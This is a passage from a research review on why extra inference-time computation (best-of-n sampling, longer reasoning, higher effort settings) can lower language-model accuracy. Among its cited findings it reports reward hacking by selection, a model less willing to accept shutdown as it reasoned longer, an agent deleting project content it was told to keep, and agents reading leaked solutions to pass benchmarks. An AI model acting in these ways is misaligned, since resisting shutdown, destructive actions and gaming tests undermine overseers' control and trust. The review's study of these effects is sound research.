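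Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain what happens when the ranking is imperfect. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest score among the correct answers is higher than the highest score among the wrong ones. Suppose both sets of scores are normally distributed, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of n scores is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean of its set. This multiplier grows with n, while the difference between the means stays the same.

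If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more varied scores, accuracy therefore rises at first and eventually falls towards zero. The highest scores of the two groups draw level at about

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

Suppose the mean scores of correct and wrong answers differ by 1, and the scores of correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. The turning point is at about seven samples if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, and at about 3,000 if it is 1.25. The formula is approximate, but it shows why one study can find steady improvement where another finds a decline.

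Yano and colleagues used several highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so the conditions for an eventual decline seem to be common.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured how large the decline can be. They drew up to 512 answers per problem from a small Llama model and chose among them with a reward model called OASST. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On a set of hard reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, so the top-scoring answer was almost always wrong. Yu and colleagues attribute this to unusual answers, which are unlike those the reward model learned to judge and sometimes get high scores for superficial reasons.

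### Programs that pass the tests but are wrong

In programming, the usual checker is a set of tests, and a wrong program can pass if the tests miss its bug. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 1% chance of being correct and a 4% chance of being wrong but passing anyway. Only one in five passing attempts is correct, no matter how many attempts you draw, so the chance of ending up with a correct program can't exceed 20%.

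In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) accepted the first program that passed a benchmark's original tests, then ran a much larger set of tests on it. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the original tests but fail the larger set. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

This limits the benefit of more attempts, but they still raise the number of correct programs, because the alternative is to return nothing. Returning nothing can be better, though, than returning a program with a hidden bug. When Stroebl and colleagues counted a correct program as +1, a wrong one as −4 and no program as 0, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even with free computation. Easy tasks produce a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts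 go to harder tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

### Methods that keep accuracy from falling

Stopping earlier is the simplest remedy. Khalaf and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), tune how strongly to select for high scores. Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point separately for each question, without knowing which answers are correct. Their program splits the scores so far into a high group and a low group, treats the high group as the correct answers, and calculates n*. It stops when the low scores vary more than the high scores and the number of samples has passed both n* and a minimum of 32. This raised accuracy on problems where best-of-n declined but, as expected, not on those where best-of-n kept improving. It would go wrong on questions where the wrong answers score higher on average.

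A program can instead keep all the samples and discount the less reliable scores. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so they subtract a penalty proportional to the prediction error from that answer's score. Like shrinkage, this penalizes the options with the least reliable estimates most. The table shows the highest accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512 samples.

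| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, the only set whose problems the network had trained on. On the other two, the program did best when it picked the most typical answer without using the reward model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that unusual answers cause much of the harm, but this reward model was so poor that the harm may be smaller with a better one.

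In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-n can get worse once n is large enough, and they give an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that is guaranteed not to, however many answers it draws. It accepts answers at random, with probabilities based on their scores, instead of always taking the top-scoring one, and a setting limits how far the result can depart from the model's usual answers. On GSM8K, its accuracy levelled off where best-of-n's fell. Yu and colleagues object that it is too conservative, because it also holds back unusual answers that are better.

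Huang and colleagues also prove that, with an imperfect reward model, in some cases no method of this kind can match the best answers the language model can produce, no matter how many answers it samples. The possible shortfall grows as the reward model's error increases and as good answers become rarer.

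## Experiments in which longer reasoning lowered language models' accuracy

A reasoning model can spend extra computation on one long answer instead of many short ones. This usually improves the answer, so researchers had to find or build tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., July 2025) presents a large collection of such tasks.

They tested nine reasoning models. Three came from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4), three from OpenAI (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3), and three were models that anyone can download (DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B). The researchers varied reasoning length in two main ways:

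- With set budgets, the prompt told the model roughly how many tokens to spend, up to 16,384, and insisted that it use them all. For OpenAI's models, the researchers used the built-in low, medium and high settings.
- With natural lengths, the prompt mentioned no budget. The researchers drew five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and compared the accuracy of the shortest answers with that of the second shortest, and so on.

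The second method only observes how much a model writes, so a fall in accuracy might just mean that models write more when they are stuck.

### Counting two objects

In one question, you have a board game and a video game. There is a 13% probability that they come from abroad, you are very unlikely to have more than 38 games, and the number is probably divisible by 2. The task is to say how many games you have. The answer is 2, as it is for all 2,500 questions in this set. Claude Opus 4 answered correctly without extended reasoning. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, its reasoning twice raised the possibility that the answer was just 2, but it then multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26.

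Each question contains one to five of these distractors. As its reasoning got longer, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. DeepSeek R1's accuracy declined the most. With five distractors and no set reasoning budget, it fell from 70% to 30%, though it showed no clear trend with set budgets. OpenAI's o3 stayed above 92% throughout, perhaps partly because it wrote less on these questions than the other two models.

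A further 2,500 questions used snippets of Python code as distractors. With set reasoning budgets, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 80% as it reasoned for longer, while o3's improved. Even after this decline, Opus 4 got more questions right than o3. As with the pathfinding agents, whether performance rises or falls with more deliberation is a poor guide to which system is better.

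Distractors from unrelated subjects did almost no harm, lowering accuracy by at most two percentage points. Gema and colleagues tried remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases and the training of language models, including a claim that 90% of models agree with the user that there are four items. The harmful distractors made a trivial question look like a difficult problem in mathematics or programming.

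The researchers tested this idea with 812 questions that imitate famous puzzles. One mentions a room of people in which there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. Opus 4 and R1 again did worse with larger reasoning budgets. With set budgets, o3 did better when the question contained more distractors, perhaps because the extra material stopped it from recognising the puzzle. The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers couldn't read o3's reasoning.

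### Predicting grades from habits

In the second task, a model predicts a student's grade, from 0 to 10, given the student's stress level and the hours a day they spend on studying, sleeping, exercise and other activities. The 500 students come from a public data set. Study time is the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the true grades, and several of the other facts are almost useless.

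One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and spent nine on physical activity. The student's true grade was 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384, because its longer reasoning gave more weight to exhaustion. That inference was wrong here, though it seems sensible for a real person. Across all the students, Opus 4's predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress as the budget grew.

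With set reasoning budgets, the typical error clearly grew with longer reasoning for Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and o3-mini, but shrank for Qwen3-32B. Without set budgets, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse as they reasoned longer.

The correlation between the Claude models' predictions and the true grades also fell as reasoning budgets grew, so a school that used the predictions to pick its best students would probably have chosen worse. Larger errors alone would not support this conclusion, because the chess endgame experiments showed that they need not lead to worse choices.

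Gema and colleagues then added the records and grades of eight or 16 other students to the prompt. Every model's predictions improved, and longer reasoning stopped making them worse for every model except o3-mini. The examples were enough to show the models that study time mattered most. Similarly, more data allowed an agent with a learned model of its surroundings to plan further ahead safely.

The examples didn't make longer reasoning useful, however. The researchers altered the data so that students who studied more got better grades overall but worse grades within each subgroup. When the examples came from the right subgroup, the typical error was 0.2 to 0.25. When they came from the wrong one, it stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 whether the models wrote 100 tokens or 20,000.

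### Logic puzzles

The third task has 200 puzzles about people standing in a row, each with a different hobby, sport, favourite flower and so on. The model has to use clues to work out facts such as where one of them stands. One clue, for example, is that the squash player is immediately to the left of the person who likes fishing. The researchers estimated that a model could fill in the largest grid in about 6,400 tokens if it made no mistakes, well below the limit of 16,000.

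On the puzzles, longer answers were less accurate for all nine models when no reasoning budget was set, but this pattern disappeared with set budgets. Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini became more accurate when prompted to reason for longer, Opus 4 improved, declined and improved again, and most of the others fluctuated. If length itself caused the mistakes, asking for longer reasoning should have lowered accuracy too. The puzzles are therefore weaker evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy than the counting questions, where Opus 4 became less accurate under both methods.

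The table shows how the accuracy of three of the models changed as their reasoning got longer.

| Task | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting with mathematical distractors, set budgets | Fell | Stable | No clear trend |
| Counting with mathematical distractors, natural lengths | Fell | Fell slightly | Fell sharply |
| Counting with code distractors, set budgets | Fell | Rose | Stable |
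| Grades without examples, set budgets | Fell | Little change | Fell |
| Logic puzzles, set budgets | Rose, fell, rose | Mostly no clear trend | Descriptions conflict |
| Logic puzzles, natural lengths | Fell | Fell | Fell sharply |

The study's main text describes a pronounced decline for R1 on the puzzles with set budgets, but an appendix describes the trend there as flat or noisy.

### Tests without a decline

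Gema and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 four standard sets of school arithmetic problems. Longer reasoning did not lower any model's accuracy on any set. One set, GSM-IC, adds irrelevant details to its problems, as the counting questions do. Its details are as easy as the problems, while the distractors in the counting questions look much harder than the questions.

These results are reassuring about ordinary use, but the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens per problem, less than they wrote on the counting questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how 16,000 tokens of reasoning would affect the models' accuracy on a simple sum.

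The same three models also attempted nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In one task, the model must answer a question using a familiar symbol that has been redefined, such as π set to 462. In another, it must give a familiar phrase an unfamiliar ending.

Longer reasoning mostly improved accuracy on these tasks or left it unchanged. On one task, which tests a rule of logic that people often get wrong, all three models stayed above 98%. The main exception was Sonnet 4 on the familiar phrases, where its accuracy dropped when it started to reason at all and then stayed level as it reasoned for longer. So the tasks on which larger models do poorly are mostly not the ones on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

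### Questions about being shut down

The researchers also used 15 sets of questions about attitudes that matter for AI safety. One set has 953 questions about self-preservation. In one question, the model's developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, which must answer that it is or isn't okay with this.

As Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning got longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71% to 72% for R1. These questions ask for a preference and have no correct answer, so the drop for Sonnet 4 is a change in behaviour, not a loss of accuracy. Its longer answers often included doubts about whether the preference was real or only simulated, which the researchers thought distinguished them from more worrying kinds of self-preservation.

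A 13-point drop over 953 questions is too large to be due to chance. But results were flat or noisy in most of the 135 combinations of nine models and 15 sets. Among the exceptions, o3-mini's answers about rewards became more short-sighted with longer reasoning. On questions about accepting changes to their goals, several models gave less desirable answers with reasoning than without it, but reasoning for longer made little further difference.

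Other studies don't suggest that longer reasoning makes models less safe in general. Gema and colleagues cite work by Zaremba and others in which more reasoning made models more resistant to adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model misbehave). In *HireWatch* (2026), which tests whether models comply with US employment law under pressure, switching on reasoning moved Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in opposite directions under two kinds of workplace memo, though one of those changes was not statistically significant.

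### Tasks on which deliberation also hurts people

Psychologists know of tasks on which people do worse when they deliberate. For example, people who describe a face in words can become worse at recognising it. Liu and colleagues (2024) used six such tasks in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* to predict where written reasoning would hurt language models.

As predicted, reasoning lowered accuracy on three of the six tasks: recognising faces, learning the rules of an artificial grammar from examples, and learning categories that have exceptions. On the other three, reasoning helped some models and hurt others. The largest drop was on the grammar task, where OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o, which answers without extended reasoning.

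That figure compares two models that differ in other ways too, and both are now old. The study's method is more useful, because it took tasks from research on people instead of using questions written to confuse a machine. But people and models may do worse on the same task for different reasons. Describing a face in words may interfere with a person's visual memory, while a language model can still use the original image as it writes.

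### Tasks in which an agent must act

An agent that edits software or operates a computer can try an idea to see whether it works. If it reasons for longer instead, it may miss evidence that would have settled the question.

Cuadron and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied about 4,000 attempts by agents to fix software problems. They used a language model to score how much each agent relied on its own reasoning instead of feedback from its environment. Agents with higher scores solved fewer problems. Harder problems could make an agent both reason more and fail more often, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the reasoning caused the failures.

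More recent experiments vary the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons, and keep the tasks the same. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models this way. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents complete by typing commands, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 tasks at the high setting and 73 at the next setting up. At that higher setting, it failed eight tasks that it had solved at the high setting and solved five new ones. All eight models failed some tasks at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest.

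This probably isn't good evidence of harm, because each agent attempted each task only once per setting, and agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If the setting made no difference and each of the 13 changed results was equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time. When Sun and colleagues ran a different set of tasks four times, they found such reversals at rates comparable to chance.

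The results on questions that need no actions are slightly stronger. Inkling, an open-weight model, attempted each of a set of graduate-level science questions four times at each effort setting, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. At medium effort, Inkling solved 21 questions that it had failed at low effort, and failed five that it had solved. Failing all four attempts is less likely to be bad luck than failing one, but the overall gain was still large.

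Sun and colleagues found that higher effort also led agents to spend more of their time checking their own work, including on tasks they went on to fail. In one task, GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort setting, but at its highest setting it rewrote the history of a software project and deleted a part it was supposed to preserve.

Some of the apparent benefit of high effort came from finding the answer instead of working it out. In one software benchmark, the project's history contained the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. So agent benchmarks can exaggerate the benefits of deliberation as well as its harms.

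A step limit can also make longer deliberation lower a model's success rate. *CLASHarness* (2026) allowed computer-using agents 20 steps per task. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 9.7 steps at low effort and 12.2 at high effort, and the share of tasks on which it ran out of steps rose from 0.8% to 6.2%. Its success rate was 21.3% at low effort, 23.8% at medium and 22.8% at high. The drop from medium to high is only one point, and a higher step limit might have removed it. High effort clearly helped other models. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gained 7.0 points over low effort, far more than chance would explain.

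### Newer models at different effort settings

Newer models have replaced all nine that Gema and colleagues tested, and many of the models released in 2026 improve steadily with more effort. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse company data, includes these average scores:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
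| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 14.2 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | not offered |

Sonnet 5.5 more than doubled its score between the lowest and highest settings. Gemini 3.8 Flash levelled off after the medium setting, and its drop of 0.7 points is too small to mean much. Long reasoning also takes up space in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can consider at once. All 65 runs that filled the window came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which has a smaller window than the other models.

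*SciResearch-Eval* (2026) is more convincing than most of these comparisons because its researchers fixed their main hypotheses before running the test. They gave models 66 tasks about judging scientific experiments and scored the ranges the models predicted for the results. The Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma and Muse did not. Qwen3.8 reasoned at length but scored poorly.

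Models use very different amounts of reasoning at their high effort settings, so comparing them at those settings doesn't control for reasoning length. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests expressions whose meaning depends on the situation, such as "here" and "this". In its experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged at most 1,076 reasoning tokens per trial, even at its max setting, while GPT-5.2 averaged 7,611 at extra-high.

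### Pictures

Extra reasoning often helps less with pictures than with text. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning produced far smaller gains in visual perception than on questions about text and symbols. A plausible reason is that a model that misreads a picture will reason from that mistake, however long it continues.

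An earlier study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), found a similar contrast within one kind of puzzle. It presented patterns of coloured squares to o3 and other models as either text or images. More reasoning effort helped more with the text, while letting the models run Python code helped more with the images.

Even very long reasoning can leave a model far behind people. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its extra-high setting used an average of 22,500 tokens per question and solved nine of 85 visual tasks, the best result of the six models. Three people averaged 96.1%. But this comparison gives no reason to think that shorter reasoning would have done better.

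Longer reasoning improves accuracy on some visual tasks. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) capped the reasoning of four Gemma 4 models at 512, 2,048 or 8,192 tokens while they answered questions about diagrams. It estimated how large the correct number could be before a model got it wrong half the time. A tenfold increase in the cap raised that number by a factor of roughly 3 to 20. More room to write plausibly helps because a model that counts in writing can keep track of what it has already counted.

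*TuringSpace* (2026) suggests that performance depends partly on where a model spends its reasoning. It tests models on interactive visual puzzles like those websites use to block automated programs. Raising the effort setting helped only some models. Across ten models at medium effort, those that wrote more tended to solve fewer puzzles, with a correlation of −0.75. Because this compares different models, it doesn't show that any of them would improve by writing less. But the stronger models wrote much more on hard puzzles than on easy ones, while the weaker models wrote nearly the same amount on both.

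### Better answers with worse probabilities

Reasoning can improve a model's choices while making its stated confidence less reliable. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested 13 open models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised accuracy on images for all 13, but for ten of them it also worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and always states a confidence of 60%. Its Brier score is 0.24. If reasoning makes it right 70% of the time but it now states 100% confidence in every answer, the score rises to 0.30, which is worse. Someone who only needs the answer is better off, but someone who uses the model's confidence to decide when to ask an expert may not be better off.

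By contrast, in *FutureSim* (2026), where agents forecast world events, more reasoning effort improved both the accuracy of GPT-5.5's forecasts and the quality of its probabilities, though the gains levelled off at the highest settings. Without reasoning, its probabilities were extremely poor. The agents could also search for information, so some of the improvement may have come from new evidence instead of longer deliberation.

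## How a chain of reasoning loses a correct answer

A model that keeps reasoning can spoil a right answer or repair a wrong one. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that at each extra step a right answer turns wrong with probability a and a wrong one turns right with probability b. If a share p of the answers is right now, the share after one more step is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

This share moves towards b/(a + b), wherever it starts. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.03, the limit is 0.6. After 20 steps, questions that start at 80% fall to about 67%, and questions that start at 20% rise to about 46%. The process therefore lowers accuracy on easy questions and raises it on hard ones, which is the reverse of majority voting.

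On the hard questions in this example, about 11% of the chains have a right answer at some point in the 20 steps but end with a wrong one, even though accuracy has more than doubled.

### The shortest reasoning that gives a right answer

Caldarella and colleagues made models answer from partial reasoning. They call the reasoning up to the point where a model first answers correctly the minimum sufficient reasoning. On questions about images, it was often empty, meaning the model answered correctly before doing any reasoning. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, the text model Qwen3 wrote an average of 372 lines per problem, while the minimum sufficient reasoning averaged 30 lines.

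Models reached a right answer and then abandoned it on about 4% to 8% of questions in one set about diagrams, and on as many as 23% of competition mathematics questions with pictures. Qwen3 did so on 22% of graduate-level science questions and 33% of AIME 2025 problems. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised its AIME accuracy from 58.3% to 91.7%. The contest has only 30 problems, so the AIME figures are rough.

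Some of these right answers were probably lucky guesses. Suppose a model makes four random guesses at a question with four options, and its last guess counts as its answer. It has a 25% chance of ending with the right option but a 68% chance of guessing it at some point. Stopping at the first right answer would appear to raise accuracy by 43 percentage points, even though the model never knew the answer.

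Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should matter most on multiple-choice questions, but they found that models abandoned right answers more often on questions with free-form answers (a rate of 0.24) than on multiple-choice ones (0.11). This is a good argument against pure guessing. But the two groups contain different questions, and a model can also switch between a few candidate answers when the question lists no options. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found about three changes of answer per chain, each soon reversed, on both multiple-choice and numerical questions.

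Caldarella and colleagues tried shortening the reasoning by stopping each model once its answer had stayed the same for five lines in a row. This halved the length, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the share of questions on which the model abandoned a right answer rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. The rise suggests that on at least 8% of the questions, the rule stopped the model at a wrong answer it would later have corrected.

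### Starting again from a right answer

A better way to measure the risk of losing a correct answer is to take a chain that has reached one and run several separate continuations from that point. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, did this with a small reasoning model on competition mathematics problems. They asked the model for an answer every 512 tokens, took the first point in each chain where the answer was right, and ran four new continuations from there. They chose these 379 points without looking at how the original chains had ended.

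Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the right answer. The losses came mostly from a few problems. At the 12 points where the original chain had ended wrong, only 47.9% of continuations kept the right answer, compared with 98.0% at the other points. So using a single value of *a* for all questions, as in the two-state example, is badly wrong for this model.

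An ideal stopping rule that knew the answers would have gained only 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 for a larger one, compared with an average of nearly 10 in Caldarella and colleagues' study. The gap is probably due in part to how often the researchers asked for an answer. When Zhou and colleagues asked every 256 tokens instead of every 512, the number of abandoned right answers in 240 chains rose from five to seven. Caldarella and colleagues asked at every line break. Problem difficulty doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the rate was still only 3.8% on a set of olympiad problems where the model got less than half right. But Zhou and colleagues tested only mathematics and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so their low figures may not apply to questions about images.

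They also tried to make the model abandon its answer. At 90 of the points, they inserted a sentence, written as if by the model, that claimed to correct an error and gave a wrong answer. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right only 32.2% of the time. When it could continue reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without the false correction. A model can therefore recover from a wrong answer in the middle of a chain, at least when the earlier working is sound and still available.

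### Errors that accumulate with each step

Longer reasoning could also prevent a model from reaching the right answer at all. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, analyse how many steps a model should divide a problem into. Suppose the problem is a sum with T additions, and the model does it in N steps. Their simplest formula for accuracy is

A(N) = α[(1 − T/C)(1 − T/(NM))]ᴺ.

M is the model's ability, measured as the most additions it can do in one step. C is the size of the largest task the model was trained to handle, and α is a constant. The first factor in the brackets is the chance of picking the right piece of the problem, and the second is the chance of solving that piece. More steps make each piece easier but add more chances to pick the wrong one.

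The table applies the formula to 20 additions, with C = 1,000 and α = 1.

| Steps | Accuracy of a weaker model (M = 20) | Accuracy of a stronger model (M = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.0% | 54.0% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 54.5% |
| 6 | 29.7% | 52.6% |
| 20 | 23.9% | 40.2% |

Accuracy rises and then falls in both columns, a pattern called an inverted U. The weaker model does best with six steps and the stronger one with three. In this formula, the best number of steps grows with the size of the task and is inversely proportional to M.

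Wu and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training small GPT-2 models to add in steps of a chosen size. On sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with five steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. This is strong evidence because the researchers set the number of steps and the sums were equally long. When they trained the model further by rewarding only correct answers, it shifted toward using five steps. A model can therefore learn a good number of steps from its results, at least when it has only a few options.

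The evidence from larger models is weaker. Wu and colleagues sampled 60 solutions of varied length for each of 30 hard mathematics problems. The most accurate length fell from 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to four for one with 72 billion. For the largest model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 percentage points more accurate than the longest ones. The optimizer's curse probably exaggerates that gap, since the best length was picked from noisy results. These were also ordinary language models, which do far less checking and backtracking than reasoning models.

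Other theories also explain the shrinking best length. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) predicts it from a different theory, and *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) attributes it to a trade-off in training, where long chains make strong models more likely to overfit. We therefore can't use this trend to determine which theory is right.

Wu and colleagues' formula also doesn't describe how a model can reach a right answer and then replace it with a wrong one. It treats any mistake as final, like the two-state model with b = 0, and assumes the reasoning ends as soon as it produces an answer. The formula does explain why dividing a task too finely leads to wrong answers.

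### Errors that become more likely along the chain

Wu and colleagues assume that the chance of a mistake at each step depends on how hard the step is, not on its position in the chain. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that later steps are riskier. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. As the chain grows, attention spreads over more text, and the model becomes less able to recover the exact state it had reached.

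They tested this mainly on puzzles in which a model must rearrange a list by swapping neighbouring items. The depth of a puzzle is the fewest swaps that solve it. Their formula for the chance of a mistake at step d is

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L,

where ε₀ is the basic error rate and L is the number of steps over which attention stays usable. With the values they fitted for GPT-4o, the chance of a mistake is about 2% at the start and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake is then about 10%, compared with 36% at a constant 2%.

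GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10 and 34% at depth 30. If its per-step error rate had been constant, it would have solved 47% at depth 30, so the per-step error rate was higher on deeper puzzles. Each of the 12 models tested fell below 50% accuracy at a depth between 19 and 31.

However, these results compare different puzzles, and deeper puzzles require more reasoning. They show that long exact tasks are hard for language models, but not that a model would do better on a given puzzle by thinking less. Finding the swaps may also get harder with depth for reasons unrelated to attention.

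To separate their explanation from one in which models merely choose a bad length, Guo and colleagues tried to correct the length:

- They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions of the ideal length. Its accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 rose by 0.9 points.
- They prompted all 12 models to reason at greater length. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.
- They told the models the correct depth. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points on average.

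Guo and colleagues had decided that if a poor choice of length were the main problem, the training should produce a gain of at least 5 points and the prompt a gain of more than 10. The small gains count against that explanation, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these thresholds themselves and that Wu and colleagues never predicted such gains. In Wu and colleagues' formula, a weak model does badly on a hard task even at its best length, as the 29.7% in the table shows. If the task is too hard for the model, whether because of attention or something else, we should expect small gains.

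The direct evidence about attention is also thin. Attention became more spread out as the chains grew, and the models were less accurate when it was more spread out, but spread and accuracy both also change with depth. Guo and colleagues calculate that the measured spread explains only about 11% of the increase in errors that their formula requires. A better test would compare equally difficult steps early and late in the same chain.

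Whatever the cause, giving the models a program that searches for the shortest solution removed most of the errors. They solved 76% to 94% of the puzzles deeper than 20 with the program, compared with 17% to 42% without it. The program solves the whole puzzle, so this is about the most that a tool could help.

### Dropping a good idea too soon

A chain can also go wrong because the model keeps changing its approach. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, call this underthinking. In their example, QwQ-32B-Preview starts a geometry problem with a method that would have worked. It drops the method after 411 tokens, goes through 24 more ideas in about 7,270 tokens without developing any idea far enough, and gives a wrong guess.

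Wang and colleagues report that reasoning models used 225% more tokens and changed approach 418% more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Hard problems could cause both the wrong answers and the changes of approach. *Know When to Stop* (2026) partly addresses this by comparing contest-problem answers of similar length, and it also finds more abandoned approaches and self-contradictions in the wrong ones.

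Over 70% of the wrong answers reportedly contained at least one idea that would have led to the right one, but grading errors could have inflated this figure. Two other language models, which had been given the correct answer, classified each idea as promising or not. In a check, this method wrongly classified about 18% of the bad ideas as promising. If those errors are independent, a chain with seven bad ideas has a 75% chance of having at least one classified as promising.

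Wang and colleagues also made words such as "alternatively" much less likely during the first 600 tokens of each new idea. The table shows the results on AIME 2024, with 32 answers to each problem.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Switching words before | Switching words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
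| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

QwQ's gain is good evidence that some switching does harm. But DeepSeek-R1 switched less than half as often after the change and gained only one point, so most of its switching was probably a sign of difficulty rather than the cause. Prompting DeepSeek-R1 to finish every idea lowered its accuracy slightly, to 72.4%.

### What the accounts predict

The four accounts disagree about where mistakes should occur and what should prevent them.

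| Account | Where mistakes should occur | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Errors accumulate | At hard steps, whether early or late | Dividing the task into the best number of steps |
| Attention weakens | Increasingly at later steps | Using a program to keep track of the state |
| Good ideas are dropped | After a change of approach | Staying with an idea for longer |
| A finished answer is lost | After the first right answer | Stopping there |

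The evidence favours some form of accumulating error in long exact calculations. Wu and colleagues' controlled sums show that the number of steps matters, and GPT-4o's results fall faster than they would with a constant error rate. It is still unclear whether attention is responsible. Guo and colleagues think that both mechanisms contribute, and that the difficulty of each step matters most on shorter tasks.

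Neither mechanism explains lost answers well. Zhou and colleagues found that ten problems accounted for 40% of the losses, which would be more evenly spread if every extra step carried a similar risk. The model also recovered from false corrections, which conflicts with the assumption that one mistake ruins the rest of the chain.

Caldarella and colleagues had a language model classify 4,842 cases in which a model abandoned a right answer about an image. The models misread the picture or drew a conclusion that didn't follow more often than they miscalculated. Calculation errors were not the most common kind for any model on any set of questions. One model correctly counted six missing bricks, then looked again, misjudged one side of the picture and answered five.

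Reconsidering an answer seems harmless most of the time. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that when models reflect on their work, they mostly confirm the answer they already have. It also cites a study that traces overthinking to conflicts between a model's first intuitive answer and its later reasoning. That would fit with losses being concentrated in a few problems, since a model has such conflicts only on some questions.

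## Whether length itself causes the errors

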